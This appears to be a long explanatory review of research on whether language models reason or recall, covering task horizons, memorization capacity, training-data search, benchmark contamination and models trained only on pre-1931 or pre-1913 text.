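Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimizing a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias, the consistent part of their error, much faster than variance, the random part. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence.

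However, random errors are easier to fix. Averaging E separate attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and the researchers confirmed this for o4-mini with up to 32 attempts. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting the wrong file.

### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model is more likely to fail than succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

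P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the curve gives a probability of one half when t equals H.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

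GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November and concluded that progress is fast but getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR's original chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

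Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during one of METR's long tasks. If it could never repair an error, a 50% success rate would require fewer than seven fatal errors per million tokens. It is much more likely that agents make more errors than that and fix most of them. They have had extensive reinforcement learning, and METR gives them tools, so an agent can run its code and read the error messages. These results show that a system writing one token at a time can complete long tasks, but they don't show that pretraining alone would be enough.

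Agents also fail for reasons other than accumulated slips. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips at a constant rate explained all the failures, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. GPT-5 seems to have lacked some ability that particular tasks required, even if it failed differently each time.

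### Stories as long as a novel

TinyStories showed that very small models can keep a children's story consistent for a few paragraphs. A novel is harder because each chapter adds facts that all later chapters must not contradict, and there is no equivalent of running code to see whether it works.

In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. Even getting the length right was difficult. When asked for 10,000 words in one go, DeepSeek's model came within 20% of the target on only 21% of first attempts, and OpenAI's on 74%.

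For longer stories, the models wrote one chapter at a time from an outline. In one method, the model worked from a summary of the story so far, which it rewrote after every chapter. In the other, it kept structured notes on each character's location, goals, knowledge and possessions, on past events, and on unresolved clues and promises. It could also search, reread and correct earlier chapters.

Another language model then looked for contradictions, using a test from *Lost in Stories* (2026). Models miss many contradictions when they read a whole novel, so Wan and Chen had the model report only places in roughly the last 10,000 words that contradicted something earlier in the novel. The table shows the number of contradictions per 10,000 words.

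| Story length in words | DeepSeek, summary | DeepSeek, notes | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With summaries, contradictions became more common in longer stories. A detail that seemed minor could be left out of the summary even though it mattered in a later chapter. With notes, the end of a 100,000-word story was hardly less consistent than the end of a 10,000-word one. When Wan and Chen removed either the notes or the ability to look back, DeepSeek's model contradicted itself more often. Much of the coherence over a whole book therefore came from the record-keeping the researchers had built around the model.

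A rate of 7.2 would mean about 70 contradictions in a 100,000-word novel, which a careful editor would not accept. But the judge may be reporting too many. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers checked 36 generated stories from a similar test. They confirmed four of the eight errors an AI judge had reported and found one it had missed. Human authors make continuity mistakes too, and neither study ran the same test on published novels, so we can't tell from these figures how far models are from human novelists.

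### Work without an answer key

Models still do worse than people in direct comparisons on some other work that is hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because no program can reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one.

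Everyday office work is also harder for models than METR's main tasks suggest. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its own employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times the figure from work inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from Google.

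Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which is not METR's own measurement, and some comes from METR's choice of tasks. The tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours without knowing anything about the company. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

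Models are also improving at judgment, though how quickly is unclear. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, a task on which models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

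## Are models repeating text that a search could find?

A model can produce a coherent answer by copying one. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens contain answers to a great many questions, so a high test score could come largely from copying such answers.

The strong form of this suspicion is that models replay stored passages. If they do, their weights must have room for those passages, long stretches of their output should appear word for word in the training text, and they should fail when no passage contains the answer.

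A weaker version of this claim is that models blend near matches. Asked when two trains will meet, a model would draw on hundreds of similar problems and substitute the new numbers, much as nost suspected GPT-3 of doing with sorting tutorials. The wording could then be new, but accuracy should be lower on questions with fewer similar passages in the training text, even if those questions are no harder.

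### How much text fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small models could store by training them on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, each model stored more bits, until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences.

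Real text takes up less room than random text because it can be compressed. At the losses that the scaling law predicts for Gopher and Chinchilla, each token needs about 2.9 bits. If 3.6 bits per weight also holds for large models, we can estimate how much of its training text a model could store:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Storage per training token | Share of the text that would fit |
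|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.4 bits | All of it |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.18 bits | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.002 bits | 0.07% |

The arithmetic therefore rules out replay as a general explanation only for models like Meta's Llama 3 8B, which could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while Morris and colleagues put its training text at about 7 terabytes. No real model has room for anything like the machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which held a reply for every possible conversation.

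Even Gopher probably stored only a small part of its training text, because a model has to see text many times to store it. When Morris and colleagues trained a small model on 8 million random sequences, it had filled only about 55% of its capacity after seeing each one roughly 250 times. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight when models had to memorize random labels, which would reduce Gopher's share to about a quarter.

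A model that can't store the whole web could still store a large library of text, since 0.07% of 15 trillion tokens is about 10 billion tokens. Reading that much would take more than two lifetimes at eight hours a day.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with the duplicates removed. The models stored details of individual passages until their capacity was full. When trained on more text, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new text, perhaps because they had to use the same weights for many passages. With enough training text, they correctly completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen. A model can therefore complete a passage correctly without having stored it, because some passages are predictable.

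Models are more likely to repeat passages that appear many times in their training data. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tested how well models predict the next word of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models did better, consistently enough that Nikolić could estimate a model's size from its scores.

Verbatim copying of ordinary text is much rarer. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained an existing model once on a million short sequences, then gave it the first 50 tokens of each. The model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.015% of web passages and 4.6% of emails from the energy company Enron. Much of the memorized email was duplicated or followed a template. In another family of models, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the rate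 of exact copying by 2.5 to 7, depending on the kind of text.

### Searching the training text

When the training text is public, researchers can look for copying directly. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens so that a program can count how often any phrase occurs in a fraction of a second. The index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. All occurrences of "the kettle began" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can count them by finding only the first and the last.

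They also used an index of 360 billion tokens to build an n-gram model, which works only by lookup. It matches the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the index, rather than only the last few words.

On text written by people, the predictor gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for one limited to five-token phrases. When at least 15 preceding tokens matched, it did so over 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr", but poor at recalling facts.

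Pure lookup can therefore predict a surprising amount of ordinary text, but it doesn't make the same mistakes as a language model. When Meta's Llama 2 gave the correct token a very low probability, lookup still predicted that token more than 20% of the time. A model that worked by finding the longest match should have predicted most of those tokens too, though the comparison is rough because Llama 2's training text was not the same as the text that lookup searched.

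*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to a model's own output. It works with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training text. For the version with 32 billion weights, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens of that text, usually in under five seconds, and highlights long, unusual phrases in the output that also appear there. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. In another, it solved a problem from the AIME math contest, and its line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in its post-training data.

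Neither match shows that the model copied the whole answer. Even if it copied a line of arithmetic, it still had to choose the calculation the problem needed. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

A failed search doesn't rule out copying either, since changing a few words can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source of code with renamed variables, especially in passages of more than 15 tokens. Exact search therefore detects replay well but blending poorly.

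### How new is the wording?

People also repeat phrases, so a count of a model's copied phrases means little without a human comparison. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues compared text from GPT-2 and three smaller models with the human-written text that followed the same openings.

In text from the models trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of two-word phrases were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word phrases, the share was 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. Most phrases of five words or more were new, and beyond six words the models' text had a larger share of new phrases than the human text. GPT-2 coined words such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". In another model's output, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure that matched no training sentence.

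The models still occasionally copied heavily. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. The models trained on Wikipedia all produced the same 100-word passage about the Boat Race, a rowing contest. That passage appears 56 times in their training text, which includes 159 very similar articles about the race.

A later comparison was less favorable to models. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that phrases of more than four tokens were less original in text from a model with 12 billion weights than in human text. Larger models were also less original than smaller ones. For the human text, the researchers used documents written after the training text was collected, because a quarter of the documents set aside for testing shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text.

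Still, models rarely copy long passages in normal use. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) had models fill gaps in publicly available text. A model that had stored the original could have repeated it, but only 1,624 of about 1.28 million responses came close to the original wording.

New wording is usually enough to rule out copying, but it isn't evidence of good reasoning. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical but fairly often contradicted itself.

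### Which documents influence an answer?

Phrase search can't find a document that taught the model something without lending it any words. The direct way to find one would be to remove each document in turn, train the model again and see whether its answer changed, but this would cost far too much. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with a method called influence functions:

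influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in the weights that most increases the loss on the document, and ∇f is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the answer. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. Counting the document more heavily in training would move the weights along −H⁻¹∇L, so the influence is positive if that move makes the answer more likely.

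The researchers used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining text. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple math problems. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer:

| Model | Factual answer found | Math answer found |
|---|---|---|
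| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but the documents with those answers were not among the most influential.

The documents that influenced the math answers often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, they included general formulas and computer code, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to the others. The answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

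This is good evidence against replay but less clear evidence against blending. A formula for the slope contains no answer to copy, but many of the other influential documents contained similar arithmetic with different numbers, as we would expect from blending. The sample was only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may have missed rare, more influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think that is unlikely for problems as common as subtracting small numbers. They didn't test harder reasoning or measure the influence of post-training.

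### Accuracy depends on frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% to over 55%. People who could read the relevant page did best on the rarer questions, so rarity didn't make the questions harder for people.

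To check whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, once without the documents relevant to certain questions. Removing those documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data.

More recent work confirms the pattern. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small open model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over 50 documents as when it appeared in five or fewer. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the results for 16 of the models with

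quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the S-shaped curve that Wang and colleagues used for the loss on individual tokens. Size and frequency explained 60% of the variation in quality. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size was worth about as much as several hundred times more publications.

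Smaller models' references got worse gradually, with some details right and others wrong, whereas a library catalog either has an entry or doesn't. Smith and colleagues suggest that models store many facts in overlapping patterns, so a common fact produces a strong signal and a rare one gets lost in interference from other facts.

Models retain something about rare subjects. On multiple-choice questions about people and things that appear only once in OLMo 2's training text, *LUMOS* (2026) reports 54% accuracy for the model with 7 billion weights and 68% for the one with 32 billion, compared with 25% for guessing. The models could often recognize such a fact even when they couldn't reliably produce it.

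We can learn little from these results about whether models reason, because nobody could work out where Dante was born by reasoning alone. Frequency effects in arithmetic are a bigger problem for the claim that models reason. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that models did better on problems with numbers that were common in their training text. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. Someone who knew how to multiply wouldn't do that much better with 24 than with 23 just because 24 is more common.

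Frequency effects don't distinguish between two explanations. The model may have been blending, or even using a table of remembered sums like the one in Gwern Branwen's argument. Or it may have learned part of a general method but handled rare numbers badly because its training data contained too few examples of them.

They may also be weaker in newer models, at least when the facts are in the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and asked the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think questions about them. If the model had been relying on what it remembered about the original names, its accuracy should have fallen most where those names were most common. The paper found no clear relationship, although it averaged how common the names were across each document, which is a crude measure.

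### When the test is in the training text

When training text includes test questions or their answers, which is called contamination, recall can look like reasoning. OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems, in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, to see how much GSM8K's publication had inflated scores.

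The new set, GSM1k, matched the old one in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on the original questions, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that gave higher probabilities to the original questions tended to drop more, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the questions. But Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems. The best models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

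A drop can have other causes. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new problems might be harder in some way that nobody controlled for, or that a model might have adapted to the style of GSM8K without memorizing any of it. The best models might also show no drop only because their developers filtered the training text more carefully. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to filter the text for that model alone.

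*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) ran a similar check by replacing all the names and concepts in a public logic test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong model, did at least as well on the new version as on the original, while a small model, Falcon3 10B, did significantly worse.

But contamination has become worse in some recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four Chinese base models a few solved problems and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, complete with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced one programming problem down to the misspelling "examble". The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every recited question as wrong:

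| Base model | Recited from HumanEval (programming) | Recited from GSM8K | Original average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 7% | 5% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 74% | 4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 80% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE goes from first place to last after the adjustment. Its true ability is probably somewhere between its two scores, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lose less than two points, so a base model can do well without reciting the test.

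Contamination can also enter during post-training. When researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions on 66 programming tasks, it included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests on 34 of them. Its predecessor did this on six tasks.

Models whose training text is secret are harder to check. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess missing answer options in multiple-choice questions. All three succeeded much more often on well-known public tests than on newly written ones, which suggests that some of the public questions were in their training text.

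New test questions soon appear in web text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found none of the 2024 AIME problems in two older collections of text, but 10% of them in a web crawl from January 2025. Reworded copies are harder to find. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) says developers now often create reworded text on purpose to get more training data, so exact searches probably miss much of the overlap. It also says shallow generalization may matter less in practice than its title suggests, since models are useful anyway. Vintage models, trained only on text from before a chosen date, avoid much of this problem because later tests can't have leaked into that text.

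### Can a search replace stored knowledge?

If pretraining mainly stored passages in a model, adding passages from the same text to its prompt should help little. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* with models of 30 million to 3 billion weights. For each question, a search program picked five passages and put them in the prompt. These came from the model's own pretraining text in some experiments and from text it had not seen in others.

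The larger models gave the right answer a higher probability when they could search text. Searching their own pretraining text produced 72% to 92% of the increase that searching new text did. So the models had failed to retain, or could not use, much of what they had trained on.

A searchable text store with one token for each of the model's weights typically gave 91% of the largest gain, and making the store up to 20 times larger added little. But search was a poor substitute for pretraining in models that had seen fewer than about five training tokens per weight. Beyond that point, adding one token to the store could replace more than one token of further pretraining.

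On multiple-choice tests, search improved accuracy most for the larger models with more pretraining. This suggests that a model needs some ability of its own to use what the search finds. Better search queries helped on questions that needed facts but made little difference on others. Singh and colleagues attribute this to those other questions being hard because of the work the model must do with the information, rather than because the information is hard to find. They tested only one simple search system, and their largest model was very small by 2026 standards.

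### Combinations and facts that no document contains

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal argued mathematically that models do more than repeat their training text. They treat each piece of text as a random combination of basic skills, such as using a metaphor or making an inference. Under their assumptions, as scaling lowers the loss, a model gets better at combinations of skills as well as at single ones. The training text can't contain examples of most combinations because there are too many.

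*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests this by picking several skills and a topic at random and asking a model for a few sentences about the topic that use all the skills. In one example, the topic was dueling and the skills included metaphor and self-serving bias. GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duelist who said that victory was as certain as an object's fall and that only uneven ground could explain a defeat.

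With about a hundred skills and a hundred topics, there are more than 7 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic. That alone doesn't prove that most are new, because DeepSeek's training text could be divided into 660 billion passages of 50 tokens. It depends on how rare the skills are. Suppose each skill appears in 1% of passages, each topic appears in 0.1%, and all of them occur independently. The expected number of passages with a particular combination is then

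660 billion × (1/100)⁵ × 1/1,000 = 0.07

so more than nine in ten combinations would appear nowhere. These rates are invented, and real skills are not independent, so some combinations would be much more common and others even rarer. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which its developers could hardly have achieved by having it store examples of each combination. Language models did the grading, however, so the exact scores are less reliable than the argument.

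Even if GPT-4 took the metaphor from one passage and the excuse from another, as a defender of blending could argue, it still had to select pieces that fit the topic and each other, and it could not have copied that selection from any single source. If blending includes this kind of selection, a lot of human writing is blending too.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can learn a fact that their training text implies but never states. The researchers gave Paris a meaningless code name and trained a model on documents that each gave the distance between the code-named city and another city. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without seeing any of the distances in its prompt or writing out its reasoning. In similar experiments, models trained on single coin flips could identify whether the coin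 was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write its definition.

No search could have found that the code name meant Paris, because the researchers had invented the name and no document linked it to the city. A search could have returned the distances, but it would not have worked out the city from them. The models' ability to infer such facts was unreliable, though, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts. The training documents also all gave evidence of the same hidden fact, whereas a fact implied by three unrelated web pages would affect a model's weights far less.

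## Can models solve problems whose answers were not in their training text?

A model can't recall an answer that nobody had written down when its developers collected the training text. Researchers can rule out recall by asking a model questions newer than its training text, or by training a model only on old text and asking it about later discoveries. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test because nobody has solved them.

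### New questions about old facts

In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) gave a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered 67.0% of all the clues correctly, and 65.0% of the 8,950 broadcast from 2025 onward, after its training cutoff. If the model had mostly been recalling published clues and their answers, its score would have dropped much further on the newer ones.

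But a new clue usually asks about a fact the model could have learned in training. The model did best on science and geography (88% and 87%), where knowing the fact is often enough, and worse on wordplay (58%). So the test shows that the model can connect an unfamiliar question with something it has stored, which is more than repeating training text but may involve little reasoning.

Noever and McKee also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 96% on 300 clues from the whole collection and 95% on 300 of the newer ones. This result is weaker evidence, because they picked the newer clues using Qwen2.5's training cutoff, and Opus 4.8 is a later model that may have trained on some of them.

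Testing whether a model can work something out for itself requires a question and an answer that are both newer than its training text. Waiting for new discoveries is slow, so some researchers instead set the training cutoff early enough that existing discoveries come after it.

### A model whose text ends in 1930

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is 20 tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token, which gives

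6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) = 2.0 × 10²²

This is close to the figure for the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3, the second largest.

Levine and colleagues measured the effect of the old text by training a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, a modern web corpus. Talkie did worse than this model on average, and clearly worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, so a model doesn't need the modern web to learn these skills.

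Errors in the scanned text probably explain some of the remaining gap. Every page had to be converted from paper to digital text, and the usual software makes so many mistakes that parts of talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* are unreadable. In controlled experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from transcripts typed by people, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

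A model's apparent ability also depends a good deal on how closely the test resembles its training text. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on texts published between 1831 and 1930. They measured whether each model assigned the highest probability to the authentic answer or to a wrong or anachronistic alternative. When filling in missing sentences and phrases, talkie ranked the authentic answer first 39.5% of the time and its web-trained twin did so 18.2% of the time. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. Commercial models still did better than talkie when the models had to write their own answers.

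Levine and colleagues tested vintage models on Python, a programming language that didn't exist until about 60 years after talkie's cutoff. They showed the models a few Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but larger vintage models solved slightly more problems than smaller ones. Every correct answer from the vintage models was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

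In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the example and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, since people wrote about ciphers long before 1930, but 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. Suppose a model simply copied the example each time with one of 50 equally likely small changes. Its chance of hitting the right one at least once would be

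1 − (49/50)¹⁰⁰ = 87%

Better evidence would be that talkie makes this particular change much more often than other small changes.

### How later facts get in

These experiments work only if nothing from after the cutoff reaches the model, which is difficult to guarantee. A library may have listed a modern reprint under the date of the original edition, or an old book may have a recent introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but talkie still names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists New Deal laws. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

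In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, going through the text about two and a half times. The model nevertheless had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced some of these leaks to journals for which the catalog gave only the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated to the Victorian era.

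To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about events from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM gave correct information about 20.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it. The second figure may understate leakage, because the model also failed to recall most events from before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 3% of later events would be in its training text (0.6 divided by 20.3). The share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one.

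Another common check is to measure whether descriptions of events after a model's cutoff are harder for it to predict. They are for TypewriterLM and talkie, while the difficulty stays roughly flat for a modern model. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840, found that difficulty can rise without a clean cutoff. Passages from after 1840 were also harder to predict for models whose training text continued past that date, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text. The writing may change over time in ways that make later passages harder to predict.

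Post-training can also bring in modern ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and talkie then trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training TypewriterLM on answers that used only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of words like "the" and "this".

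A single encyclopedia article leaked into the training text could contain the whole answer to a test of discovery, whereas a few leaks hardly matter for an ordinary history test.

### Nineteenth-century physics and the quantum

Michael Hla wanted to know whether a model limited to nineteenth-century physics could arrive at quantum theory or relativity from the observations that led to them. He first trained GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion weights, on 22 billion tokens of old text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one version, lists three further stages: more pretraining on physics texts, then training on example answers about physics, then reinforcement learning on problems where an observation contradicts the old theories.

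One such problem concerns the photoelectric effect. Light knocks electrons out of metal, but below a certain frequency even very bright light doesn't, which shouldn't happen if light is only a wave. Other problems involve radioactive decay and the light that hot objects give off. The model has to explain why the physics it was trained on can't account for the results.

This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later one did better. Hla's page doesn't define the scale, so the score may not mean it solved 58% of the problems. Hla also chose the version whose test score was highest during training, which tends to make the score higher than it would be on new problems.

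It is also unclear how much of the answer the model had already seen. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the usual base model's text "includes some post-1900 data". Hla built the physics versions on a model whose page, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, gives 1905 as the end date of the added physics texts. Quantum theory began in 1900, when Max Planck proposed that hot objects give off energy in fixed amounts. Hla has since trained a separate series in which both the base model's text and the physics texts stop at 1900.

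Even if the training text were perfectly clean, the result would be little evidence of what pretraining alone can do, because reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reasoning about exactly this kind of contradiction. If the rewards favored explanations that resemble modern physics, they would also have steered the model toward them.

### Could a model have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious version of this test, which is to see whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

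Tom Zahavy, who works at the same company, argues that a language model could not. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Suppose that running two heaters on one circuit blows the fuse. Deduction is predicting a blown fuse from that rule and the sight of two heaters. Induction is arriving at the rule after seeing many blown fuses. Abduction is seeing a blown fuse and guessing that somebody has plugged in a second heater, or inventing a new rule to explain a surprising event.

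Zahavy accepts that models are good at induction and getting better at deduction, but calls them "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produced Einstein's starting assumptions. Zahavy mainly argues that Einstein had almost no data to guide him. Newton's theory fitted nearly every measurement. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have added a planet instead of revising the geometry of space and time.

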